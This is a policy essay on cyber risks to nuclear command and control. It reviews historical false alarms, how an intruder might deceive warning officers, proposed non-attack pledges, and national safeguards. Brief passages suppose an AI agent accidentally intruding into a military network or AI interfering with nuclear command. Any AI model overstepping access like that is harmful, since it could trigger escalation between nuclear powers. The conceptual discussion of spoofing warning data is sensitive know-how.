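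By then, NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but an Arms Control Association article says that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown was writing less than two weeks after the event and had access to the records, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

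The alarm of June 3, 1980, was less convincing. At about 2:26 a.m., Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed ICBMs, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles. NORAD, the supposed source of the data, detected no missiles.

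Officers rejected the warning within minutes for three reasons, according to Senators Hart and Goldwater's *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different things.

The fault was in a chip in a communications device. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message to show that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its officers could not see the error. A Pentagon talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, records a smaller version of the problem on May 28. The alarm happened again on June 6, when NORAD recreated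 the June 3 setup to find the cause, and bomber crews again started their engines.

Engineers added a display of outgoing messages and changed the format of the test message. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had been told to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, but now, under most conditions, he had to check NORAD's data against the sensors' data first. The chip cost 46 cents, and GAO estimated that the repairs and a new test facility cost more than $16 million.

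Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had corrected the machines' mistake and many more steps would have been needed before war began. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgments can be true, because starting a bomber's engines is far from ordering it to attack.

One well-known story suggests that a false alarm nearly reached the president. According to the memoir of Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, Odom reported that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive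 dates the call to November 1979, but the Arms Control Association dates it to June 3, 1980, which better fits a 3 a.m. call. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski. If it is accurate, Brzezinski held back because he wanted confirmation before waking the president, not because he doubted the first report.

### Petrov's five missiles

On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one ICBM and then four more. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warnings. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite center near Moscow, reported a false alarm instead of an attack.

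Petrov later said he expected a real American first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new warning system, and ground radars did not confirm the launches. But he had to decide before he could be sure. U.S.-Soviet relations were very tense because the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

Schwartz and Horowitz think Soviet leaders might have ordered immediate retaliation if Petrov had reported an attack. That is possible, but his superiors would also have had to believe the warning, and they too might have waited for radar to confirm it.

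The Soviet Union was less cautious that November, when it raised the readiness of some nuclear forces during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute part of this scare to a computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials had fed it data that tended to confirm what they already feared.

### Could an intruder fool the same officers?

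These false alarms were accidental, so no one had tried to make them convincing. In June 1980, random numbers produced displays that contradicted each other. A capable intruder would try to send the same data to every command post and make the missiles appear in a plausible order.

The 1979 alarm is a better guide to deliberate deception because the simulation was realistic and appeared at several command posts. Wright (2015) notes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the displays showed the unmistakable pattern of an all-out attack. The direct sensor data revealed the error. It would also have exposed an intruder who controlled only NORAD's processing, but might not have exposed one who could also alter the data on the direct lines.

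Modernization could make that check stronger or weaker. More satellites provide more independent observations, but if officers see only a combined picture from one processing center, they may have nothing to compare it with. The safeguard that worked in 1979 depends on people having separate access to the original data and being trained to use it.

An intruder could also exploit what officers expect. Petrov doubted an attack with only five missiles, so someone trying to fool an officer like him would show hundreds. In other situations, a single missile might be more convincing. Odom once received a false report of one submarine-launched missile off the coast of Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*, he told Brzezinski that the report had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes he had left.

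It may be easier to make officers doubt a real warning than believe a false one. An attacker who caused several false alarms could lead officers to distrust the next warning. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack if erroneous data had come first. On June 3, the false indications and the conferences about them lasted about half an hour, roughly the flight time of a Soviet ICBM, and there was confusion even after officers knew the data was wrong.

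Officers today know that an intruder could plant false data. That should make them slower to accept a surprising warning, but it also gives them a new reason for alarm. In 1980, officers could relax once they had traced a false warning to a faulty chip. If officers today traced one to an intruder during a crisis, they would have to ask why the intruder wanted to deceive them and what else had been changed.

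### How far past caution can reassure

Skeptics who study behavior point out that governments have carried out many cyber operations without starting a war. Lonergan and Lonergan suggest several reasons in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*. Secrecy gives leaders time to calm down, and being able to deny an operation helps both sides avoid a public confrontation. Leaders may also prefer to keep their access for spying rather than lose it in an attack.

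The false alarms and the wargame also support this argument, because officers looked for reasons to doubt the warnings and players rarely used nuclear weapons even when facing an invasion.

However, Lonergan and Lonergan make an exception for threats to nuclear command, where they think a cyber operation could cause inadvertent escalation. Healey and Jervis (2020) argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* that cyber operations that let rivals compete without violence in calm times may push them towards war in an acute crisis. The record of cyber operations that did not escalate includes no known attack on a nuclear power's command network during a crisis.

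Differences between countries also limit what the studies can show. According to a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, the risk of cyber operations leading to armed conflict is low, but a rival may see escalation where the attacker sees none. Most of the wargame's players were American, and the respondents in the surveys described here were American or British, so the results provide little evidence of how leaders in Beijing, Moscow or Pyongyang would react.

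Players are also not leaders, so they may react differently. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a comparison of 162 pairs of experiments in which the public and elites reacted in the same direction more than 98 percent of the time, but other studies have found larger differences on nuclear issues. Even a former head of state playing online knows that nobody will die. That could make players bolder than real leaders, or calmer, since leaders in a real crisis may have gone without sleep and fear for their families.

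There have been so few serious alarms that the historical record is weak evidence about rare disasters. According to Hart and Goldwater, American officers held 147 conferences about possibly threatening detections between January 1979 and June 1980. Only four alarms reached the next level, which brings in more senior officials, and none reached the conference that includes the president. If each of the four had carried a 20 percent chance of disaster, there would still have been a 41 percent chance that all four passed safely. Even if all 147 detections had been equally dangerous, which they were not, a 2 percent risk each would have left about a 5 percent chance of no disaster.

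Those figures show how much danger could remain despite a perfect record, but the real risk was probably far lower for most alarms. The record is also biased, because an alarm that had led to a large nuclear war might have left few people to study it.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist quoted by the National Security Archive, argues that the same American errors could have had worse results if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political confrontation. Another danger was that Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and raise their own readiness. In 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon about such a chain reaction, and an unnamed official could not rule it out but hoped that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

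## Promises not to attack nuclear command networks

The false alarms that officers rejected in 1979, 1980 and 1983 came from accidental errors. Rival governments could promise not to introduce errors deliberately into each other's systems. Former officials and scholars have proposed several versions of that promise since 2014, but no two nuclear rivals have publicly made one.

### What the proposals would forbid

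Danzig (2014), a former US secretary of the Navy, made an early proposal for such promises in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*. He advised the United States to seek agreements with Russia and China that would rule out cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems, as Marks (2014) reported in *CNAS: Make cyber deals with Russia, China*. In a talk also titled *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*, Danzig (2015) argued that each side should want the other to be sure it can retaliate, because a government that doubts this may panic and strike first. If rivals enter each other's networks, mutual assured destruction (MAD) becomes what he calls mutually unassured destruction (MUD).

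American and Chinese experts then worked on the question together for four years. Levite, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*, consider a promise not to enter the core of the other side's command network at all, even to spy. They describe four versions:

1. Both governments agree on a general description of the core, such as command posts, early warning, weapons, the links between them and their power supplies. All of it is then off limits.
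2. Each government gives the other a list of particular systems. It need not wait for a list in return, but it has to accept that the other side may stray into anything it leaves out.
3. Neither government names anything. If one finds an intruder in a core system and traces it to the other, it complains, and the other must withdraw at once or give a reassuring explanation.
4. Any of these promises applies only in peacetime.

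The study also discusses narrower promises. The two governments could leave each other's most important military satellites alone, or agree that only a national leader may order an attack on nuclear command. They could also promise to control hackers who work for them or operate from their territory.

Acton suggests that governments agree not to launch cyber operations "of any kind" against each other's nuclear forces and command systems. As a first step, he suggests they assure each other that only a head of state or government can approve such an operation.

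The broadest proposal, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023), came out of talks between American and Russian experts from 2019 to 2021. It would forbid both spying and attacks, in peacetime and in periods of tension, and would also cover missiles, warhead factories and suppliers. The United States and Russia would also promise not to interfere with the nuclear forces of any state that complies with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). That condition excludes North Korea, so the United States could keep trying to sabotage North Korean missiles.

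Thies makes a much more modest proposal in *"Hacking" Away at Risks Arising at the Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*. The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognizes would jointly acknowledge the danger, and pairs of them would then compare how they assess the risks of their own cyber operations.

### A ban on attack or a ban on entry

Danzig's proposal bans only attacks, while the others also ban spying. A ban on attacks alone is easier to accept, but an intruder could plant malware, leave it dormant and claim to have kept the promise. The voluntary rules that a UN expert group, with American, Chinese and Russian members, agreed on in 2015 have a similar gap. Under one of them, states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure. China could say that the Volt Typhoon intrusions, which American agencies regard as preparation for sabotage, complied with this rule because they damaged nothing.

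A ban on any entry closes the gap. It would also spare defenders many of the cases in which they might mistake spying for attack preparation. But the intrusions they still found would look more threatening, because a larger share would be attack preparation. Suppose, with invented figures, that without a pledge defenders would find 100 intrusions over several years, 80 for spying and 20 to prepare an attack. Either ban would stop 5 of the 20 attack preparations, and a ban on entry would also stop 60 of the 80 spying intrusions. Attack preparation would then account for 15 of the 35 remaining intrusions under the ban on entry, compared with 15 of 95 under the narrower ban.

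| | Spying | Attack preparation | All intrusions | Share preparing an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pledge | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Ban on attack | 80 | 15 | 95 | 16% |
| Ban on any entry | 20 | 15 | 35 | 43% |

Which ban is safer depends on how leaders reason. A leader who calmly weighs the odds, and takes drastic steps only if the chance that an intruder is preparing an attack is above 40 percent, would never reach that threshold under a ban on attack but would reach it 35 times under a ban on entry. A leader who assumes the worst about every intruder would be alarmed 95 times under a ban on attack and 35 times under a ban on entry. Leaders in a crisis are probably closer to the second type, which favors the ban on entry.

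### Acting alone

A government can also make the promise by itself. The Nuclear Threat Initiative calls this a "non-targeting pledge". *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* (Perkovich and Levite, 2021) argues that China and the United States need not wait for each other before taking steps to lower the danger.

In April 2022 the United States promised on its own not to destroy satellites in tests of missiles fired from the ground. More than 30 countries have since made the same promise, though Russia and China have not. Anyone with a good radar can detect a violation, because such a test leaves a cloud of debris. Governments could not check a promise not to hack nuclear command networks in the same way, because hacking leaves no such evidence.

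A unilateral promise needs no negotiation over definitions, but the next leader can drop it. According to Levite and colleagues, Chinese observers already complain that they cannot rely on American reassurances because American policy changes so often with new administrations. A mutual pledge gives each side more reason to keep its word, since a government that breaks the pledge also releases its rival from it.

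### What Washington and Moscow agreed in the 1970s

The nearest precedent is an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war that the United States and the Soviet Union signed on September 30, 1971. Article 3 requires each country to notify the other immediately if its missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects or if there are signs of "interference with these systems or with related communications facilities". This duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war between the two countries.

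The negotiators were not thinking of malware, but the agreement's wording is broad enough to include it. The agreement has no end date, and China is not a party to it. It requires the victim to report interference but doesn't forbid the interference itself. A victim may prefer to stay silent, because a notice reveals a weakness and shows that defenders have found the intruder.

An actual prohibition followed in 1972, when each side promised in the treaty limiting missile defenses "not to interfere with the national technical means of verification" of the other. These means are a country's own tools for checking compliance with a treaty, above all its satellites. The two governments repeated the rule in later arms-control treaties, including New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons from 2011.

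This rule protected satellites only as a means of verifying a treaty. An early-warning satellite that also recorded missile tests might have qualified, but a cable carrying launch orders would not have. Two features are still relevant to a cyber pledge: the treaties did not list the protected satellites, and each side tolerated being watched because it wanted to watch the other.

The rule lapsed when New START expired in February 2026. A 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests has a similar clause, but it covers only the means of monitoring those tests.

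### Nobody can see compliance

Inspectors can count the warheads on a missile, but they can't search a foreign intelligence agency's computers for operations against their own country. The Nuclear Threat Initiative concedes that it may be impossible to verify a cyber pledge with confidence.

Acton replies that a pledge might be enforceable even if it isn't verifiable. Each government is presumably searching its own networks all the time, so one tempted to break into another's has to consider that the target may discover the intrusion and respond in kind.

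How well a pledge deters break-ins depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose a break-in is worth 10 units to the government behind it, and the target has a 20 percent chance of discovering it. If that government would lose 20 units on discovery, its expected loss is 4 and the break-in is worthwhile. If breaking a promise raises the loss on discovery to 60, the expected loss is 12 and the break-in is no longer worthwhile. But if the chance of discovery is only 5 percent, the loss on discovery would have to exceed 200 to deter the break-in. A pledge would therefore be easier to enforce if defenders had better AI, and harder if AI helped intruders hide.

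Responding in kind to a violation would mean breaking into a rival's nuclear network, perhaps during a crisis. Public exposure or sanctions would be safer. Defenders could also blame the wrong country, or find malware that a rival planted before the pledge and never removed. Governments would need time to remove old malware before the pledge took effect, and a rule requiring the victim to ask for an explanation before responding.

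Acton cites a 2015 agreement between Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping as evidence that unverifiable promises can work. They promised that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for their companies. In 2018 an American counterintelligence agency judged that Chinese cyber activity was at "lower volumes" than before the agreement, but by the end of that year American officials were accusing China of breaking it. A much worse case is the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its germ-weapons program.

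Cheating on a cyber pledge would do less harm to the honest side than cheating on disarmament. A country that destroys its weapons while its rival keeps them is weaker, whereas one that stays out of its rival's nuclear networks loses intelligence and a possible weapon but can still defend its own networks as before. A pledge also gives officials who oppose a risky operation an argument to use inside their own government. These are good reasons to make the promise even without verification, provided that nobody searches less carefully for intruders because of it.

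### Naming the protected systems

A list of protected systems tells an enemy what matters most. It may also suggest that everything else is fair game.

India and Pakistan accept some risk by telling each other where their nuclear facilities are. Under an agreement signed in 1988, they promise not to attack these facilities, and they have exchanged lists of their locations every January since 1992. The lists cover reactors, fuel plants and similar sites, many of which are easy to see from space, whereas the layout of a command network is far more secret.

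Levite and colleagues try to avoid the problem in their first and third versions. The first describes the systems only in general terms, such as "early-warning satellites and radars", which reveals little that a rival doesn't know. Under the third, a state complains only after an intrusion, so it reveals nothing in advance. But in complaining, the victim has to reveal that it found the intruder and that the system is important, and the intruder's government may learn more from this than from the break-in.

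### Systems that do two jobs

A pledge that excludes the systems nuclear and conventional forces share would omit those an enemy is most likely to attack in a conventional war. But covering them would require each military to spare equipment that helps the other side fight, and governments might even move conventional traffic onto protected links to shield it.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes that the two sides define which systems are nuclear, conventional or both. That could prevent some mistakes, but it makes the problem of secrecy worse. Limiting the pledge to peacetime is simpler, because neither side then has a battlefield reason to disable a satellite that serves both nuclear and conventional forces.

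Levite and colleagues suggest a separate rule for early-warning and other strategic satellites as another way to avoid deciding where the nuclear network ends. Governments could protect these satellites regardless of what else the satellites are used for. The rule could also ban only some methods. For example, it might forbid spoofing, which feeds a system false signals and could show a government missiles that don't exist. It might still allow jamming, which drowns out real signals, although this can also frighten a government by cutting off its view.

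### Giving up intelligence

A promise to stay out would cost governments the intelligence they seek in these networks about whether an attack is coming.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative answers that such information would probably not be decisive, so losing it would not seriously affect either side's calculations. It gives no evidence for this, and a leader trying to tell an exercise from preparations for war would probably disagree. A narrower claim is easier to defend: governments would still have satellites, intercepted signals and human agents, and a rival that discovers this kind of spying is less likely to think its command network is under attack.

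Rivals could also share some information openly. In June 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to open a center in Moscow where officers from both countries would exchange early-warning data around the clock. It never opened. The governments could not agree on taxes and legal liability, and Russia was increasingly worried about American missile defenses. The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes a virtual center, which would avoid some of these disputes and could include China. Data on missile launches would help officers check whether an alarm was false, but not learn what a rival's leaders were planning.

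### Keeping the option to disarm an enemy

The American participants in the joint study objected mainly for military reasons. They assumed that China would start any war, and they didn't want to give up ways of stopping China from escalating with conventional or nuclear missiles. They also doubted that China would comply with a ban. Most of the Chinese participants welcomed a ban, which they thought would reduce the pressure on China to build more weapons and keep them on higher alert. They said China was unlikely to attack American nuclear command anyway, because they doubted it could do so as effectively as the United States could attack China's. Both groups therefore believed in 2021 that the United States would give up more than China under a ban.

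A promise not to attack nuclear command networks that applies only in peacetime would also remove much of the option to attack them in wartime, because attackers have to break into them well in advance.

Danzig replies that a country is safer if its rival feels sure of its own deterrent. This argument is persuasive for the United States and Russia, because neither can expect to disarm the other. It is more contentious when applied to China. Levite and colleagues explain that Washington has resisted acknowledging its vulnerability to Chinese retaliation, partly because its Asian allies fear that it would then be less willing to defend them. Few American officials would accept the argument for North Korea.

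Another reply is that if cyberattacks on nuclear command are as unreliable as the technical skeptics believe, a government gives up very little by renouncing them. A government that isn't ready to do so could promise that only its leader may approve one. This would keep the option while assuring the rival that no junior officer or agency could order an attack on its own.

### What Biden and Xi agreed

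In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted by Lonergan (2026) in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*. This understanding is easy to confuse with a promise not to attack nuclear command networks, but it does not include one.

The statement covers who makes the decision, but not intrusions into the networks that inform the decision or carry it out. If Chinese hackers planted a false warning in an American system, or American hackers cut off a Chinese command post, neither government would have broken its word, because humans would still control both arsenals. The same would be true if a president ordered a launch because of forged data.

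The statement is also not a formal commitment. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow algorithms that launch weapons by themselves, but have not yet formally renounced them.

### Where the governments stand in late 2026

New START has no successor, and a May 2026 conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the lack of a successor to New START mainly to the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal. It doubts that governments can adapt the Cold War model of arms control to three major nuclear powers.

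The paper is more hopeful about agreements on AI. It argues that militaries adopt AI slowly, so an agreement reached now would stay relevant for years. Many AI standards and tests are also public because companies developed them, which makes them easier to cite in an agreement than secret military programs. This openness would not help much with a pledge on nuclear command, where almost everything is secret.

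In September 2026, American and Chinese experts in unofficial talks on AI warned that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave either government with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), the talks help inform official discussions. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists the experts' main proposals as red lines around nuclear systems, human control over cyberattacks with serious consequences, and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) notes that the proposals build on the principle that Biden and Xi endorsed. Red lines around nuclear systems would go well beyond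 that principle.

Official talks have gone less far. Later that month President Donald Trump received Xi at the White House. In their accounts of the meeting, China affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", and the United States announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The passages that Lonergan quotes don't mention nuclear command networks, and she notes that the arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement. She regards them as confidence-building measures (voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other) rather than arms control.

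The incident channel could still be useful. If an American company's AI agent accidentally entered a Chinese military network, Washington could tell Beijing before Beijing drew its own conclusions. This would be like the 1971 duty to give notice, except that the intruder's government would give it. Washington would first have to know about the intrusion, however, and OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about a much less sensitive one.

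Washington and Beijing have also disagreed about how to begin. According to Levite and colleagues in 2021, the United States wanted China to admit that it had offensive cyber forces and to discuss their use. China wanted the United States to admit that its own cyber forces were superior and could threaten China's ability to retaliate. Chinese officials believed that trust had to come before agreements on concrete disputes, while American officials believed that concrete acts of restraint created trust. The Chinese experts supported a ban, but their support was not an offer from their government.

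Russia's current position is harder to establish. In September 2020 President Vladimir Putin proposed an agreement on preventing cyber incidents, modeled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement that still governs encounters between American and Russian warships. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, American diplomats had suggested something similar since at least 2017. Such an agreement would provide for notice of exercises and contact between officers, which would reduce misunderstandings but would not bar cyber operations against nuclear networks. The experts finished their talks a few months before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and when they published their proposals the following year, they admitted that it was a poor time for new ideas.

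## What a state can do on its own

A government can change its own networks, forces and orders even if its rivals won't make commitments. Perry World House finds that nuclear-armed states in 2026 are investing in deterrence rather than cooperation. Several unilateral measures fit that priority because they also make retaliation more certain. All of them have drawbacks, and some make others less effective.

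### A simple backup

If an intruder cuts a leader off from the forces, a backup channel for sending orders restores contact and removes much of the pressure to fire early. The backup has to be independent, so that it still works if the main network fails. It also has to be dissimilar, to avoid what Lindsay calls software "monocultures", in which many machines run the same program and share its flaws.

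Suppose, with invented figures, that an intruder has a 20 percent chance of disabling the main network and a 20 percent chance of disabling the backup. If the networks have nothing in common, the chance of losing both is 4 percent. If a shared flaw accounts for 10 of those 20 percentage points, the chance of losing both rises to about 11 percent.

*Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* recommends that designers first decide which functions are essential to nuclear operations. A bomber crew has to receive its orders, for example, but might not need to report damage or accept new targets in flight. Designers would keep the sensors that prevent a warhead from exploding before it has gone through the expected conditions of delivery. They would build a small system around these essential functions, and could put the same functions into a separate backup. A small system has fewer places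 where a flaw could go unnoticed. But users have to give up features, and according to the essay, those who want more functionality win most disputes over this tradeoff.

A backup also gives a forger a second way to send a false order, and crews need a rule for what to do if the backup and the main system conflict. A backup deters attacks only if rivals know about it, so Lindsay wants governments to advertise their resilience. But rivals may not believe a vague claim, and a detailed one would help an attacker.

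Lin (2021), in *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, recommends running old and new command systems side by side until the new one has proved reliable. Engineers have spent decades correcting the old system's faults, a record no new system can have. Lin concedes that this would take more people and money for several years but considers it worthwhile. Malware could enter where old and new equipment connect, so engineers would have to compare the two systems' results without wiring them together.

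### Doing it by hand

Manual procedures protect against automated systems that stop working or give wrong answers. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* gives the example of planning in-flight refueling for bombers. Staff who can still plan refueling by hand can take over if the computer fails and notice when its plan makes no sense. Engineers have to design for manual control from the start, which they have not always done.

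The essay also advises all operators to work as if an enemy had already compromised their network, because they generally don't know how secure it is. That would slow them down, and people often bypass security measures that get in the way of their jobs.

Relying more on people makes them more attractive targets. Shaw and colleagues describe how an adversary could use AI and commercial data to identify members of a nuclear organization and deceive or extort them through private messages. Manual control of a weapon would also need its own two-person rule, or it could become a way around the electronic locks.

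### Separate networks or more of them

If nuclear forces had their own satellites, links and processing centers, an enemy could attack conventional networks without damaging nuclear command by mistake. Malware would also be less likely to spread between conventional and nuclear systems.

But the government would have to buy many things twice. For example, reserving the early-warning satellites for nuclear warning would leave troops less protected against conventional missiles until they had their own satellites.

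The United States has instead been moving toward closer links between nuclear and conventional systems. In 2020 General John Hyten said that NC3 would operate in parts of a planned network connecting the sensors and weapons of all the services. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon has also looked to commercial systems for future NC3 improvements. The way equipment is funded encourages this trend, because the services buy it and most of their needs are conventional. Lin proposes giving Strategic Command the authority to buy nuclear command systems itself.

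Separation can also make a deliberate attack more tempting unless the network has many paths, as Schneider pointed out in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*. Those paths are expensive, so separation and redundancy compete for money when the budget is fixed.

Suppose a dedicated link, hardened and used only for nuclear command, costs 4 units, and shared capacity on a conventional or commercial link costs 1. With 12 units, a government can buy three dedicated links or twelve shared ones. The twelve are harder to cut completely, but an enemy will probably attack some of them in any conventional war. The government could instead buy two dedicated links for the essential functions and four shared ones. Leaders who lost the shared links would then have less reason to think they were losing control of their nuclear forces.

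### Lower alert and more time

More time to decide reduces the danger of a launch based on a false warning, whether the warning was caused by an intruder or a broken chip. A government can give up launch on warning while leaving its missiles ready to fire. It can also make a fast launch physically impossible, for instance by storing warheads away from their missiles.

Lin accepts that giving up launch on warning would weaken deterrence somewhat, but it would give technicians time to check whether a computer had failed. He adds that the risk of a cyber failure becomes relatively more important as a real attack on the ICBMs becomes less likely. If a real attack and a convincing false warning each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year, a convincing warning is as likely to be false as real. If only the chance of a real attack falls, to 1 in 10,000, ten out of eleven such warnings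 will be false.

Lin also suggests that eliminating the silo missiles could reduce the cyber risks that come with short warning times. The United States would then depend on bombers, submarines and the radio links that reach them, and an attacker would have far fewer targets to destroy.

Waiting to retaliate also makes the command network more important, because the order has to get through after warheads have landed. A government that lowered its alert level without a backup that could survive an attack might feel less secure.

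Storing warheads separately from missiles can also make a crisis more dangerous, because a government that starts putting them back appears to be preparing an attack, and its rival may feel pressure to strike before it finishes. Dropping the plan to launch on warning avoids that danger, but rivals can't see that the plan has changed.

### Lines that survive an attack

A leader who can reach a rival can ask about a strange warning or explain an intrusion. Lin recommends maintaining assured channels between nuclear adversaries. The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, describes its CATALINK project in *IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino, 2026). The project aims to build a resilient global communications system to prevent conflicts from starting or escalating.

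A crisis hotline should share as little equipment as possible with nuclear command and the public telephone network. Otherwise, one attack could both cause an alarm and prevent anyone from explaining it. Using several routes and simple devices would make the hotline harder to disable. A government can build and staff its own end, but it needs another government to run the other.

A crisis line is also a valuable target for forgers. AI can imitate a leader's voice, so short written messages with a digital signature would be safer than calls, although a signature doesn't show whether a message is true. Regular tests would reveal a broken line before a crisis. The tests should look nothing like real messages, because NORAD's 1980 false alarms began with a test message in the same format as an attack report.

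### Fail-safe reviews

The term "fail-safe" dates from at least 1958, when an Air Force memorandum described bombers that would take off on alert but not continue to their targets without a further order. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) uses it more broadly for safeguards that keep a fault from ending in catastrophe. A fail-safe review searches weapons, networks and procedures for ways such safeguards could fail.

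The United States carried out its first review between 1990 and 1992. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Fail-Safe Review*, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney chose former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick to chair the committee. The one result Berghofer could identify is that the Navy added coded control devices to its Trident submarine missiles in the late 1990s. Such devices make an unauthorized launch harder but add a part that could fail when a launch is authorized.

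Former senator Sam Nunn proposed new reviews in March 2020, according to the European Leadership Network's *Global nuclear fail-safe meeting summaries and related documents*. Congress required one in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2022, citing new threats in cyberspace, space and information warfare. The review had to be independent and cover the weapons, NC3 and the warning system. One purpose was to prevent cyber risks that could lead to unauthorized or inadvertent nuclear use.

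Little is public about the review beyond the fact that it took place. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* says the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that Congress had not yet been briefed, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative is probably better informed because it worked with Congress on the requirement. Neither source gives any findings, and Berghofer found no public statement from the Trump administration about acting on them.

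A review takes no negotiation and costs little compared with new satellites. But it produces a list of weaknesses that a spy would value highly, and officials may rely on its conclusions after they are out of date.

Berghofer knows of no other nuclear-armed state that has carried out a comprehensive review. France comes closest to being open. Its defense code describes how it keeps the people who secure its weapons separate from those who would use them, and the government reports to parliament on the system. Britain has a secretive group that appears to monitor weaknesses in its nuclear forces. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan.

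Before the April 2026 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Support for Space Security and Stability* urged the treaty's five recognized nuclear powers to consider a joint statement supporting fail-safe measures.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 17, 2026) calls for "AI-informed" reviews in every nuclear-armed state. It argues that earlier reviews may have relied on assumptions that no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment is central and that engineers can test the technology adequately. Developers of advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand AI.

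The proposal covers not only launch decisions but also intelligence analysis, targeting and other work that shapes what a leader believes. Reviewers would first have to find out where AI is already in use. The American review ended before any AI model could complete the expert-level hacking exercises that the best models now mostly solve, so it probably already understates the threat.

### The cyber defense that Congress ordered

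In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2024, Congress required a "threat-driven cyber defense construct" for NC3. The provision, in the notes to *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, gave the defense secretary until June 2024 to form a team of senior officers from the services, Strategic Command, Cyber Command, the NSA and the Pentagon's information systems agency. The team's leader had until December 2024 to produce the construct and a schedule.

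The law bases the design on three elements:

- Zero trust architecture, in which a network does not trust users or machines merely because they are already inside it. An intruder who takes over one computer then has a harder time reaching the next.
- Analysis of data from individual machines and the network, which can reveal unusual behavior.
- Tools for quickly investigating and stopping a suspected intrusion.

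These measures can limit the damage from a flaw nobody has found yet. But every added check can delay a real order, and a central service that approves each connection could become a new target for attackers. Old equipment may not produce the data defenders need.

The team's mandate ends in October 2028 unless the secretary extends it. The law requires yearly briefings to Congress but no public report, so outsiders may never learn how much of the design the Pentagon has put in place.

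In December 2022 Congress also extended the annual assessments of the network, which were due to end in 2027, to the end of 2032. It replaced the quarterly briefings on enemy capabilities with briefings on any intrusion or anomaly found in NC3, including the theft of design information from contractors. Officials have to state when none has been found.

### Controlling one's own hackers

A government can also take care to alarm other countries less often. Its hackers may enter a foreign network for an ordinary military reason without knowing that the network also carries nuclear orders. Requiring senior approval for operations near such networks would make a senior official weigh the intelligence or military gain against the risk of frightening a nuclear power.

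Lin proposes that war plans include impact statements, which would make planners consider whether an enemy could mistake an attack on conventional systems for one on nuclear systems. To do this, nuclear planners need to know which systems their own hackers have access to. Otherwise, a president might try to reassure a rival by, for example, lowering the alert level of American bombers while the rival was discovering American malware in its command posts.

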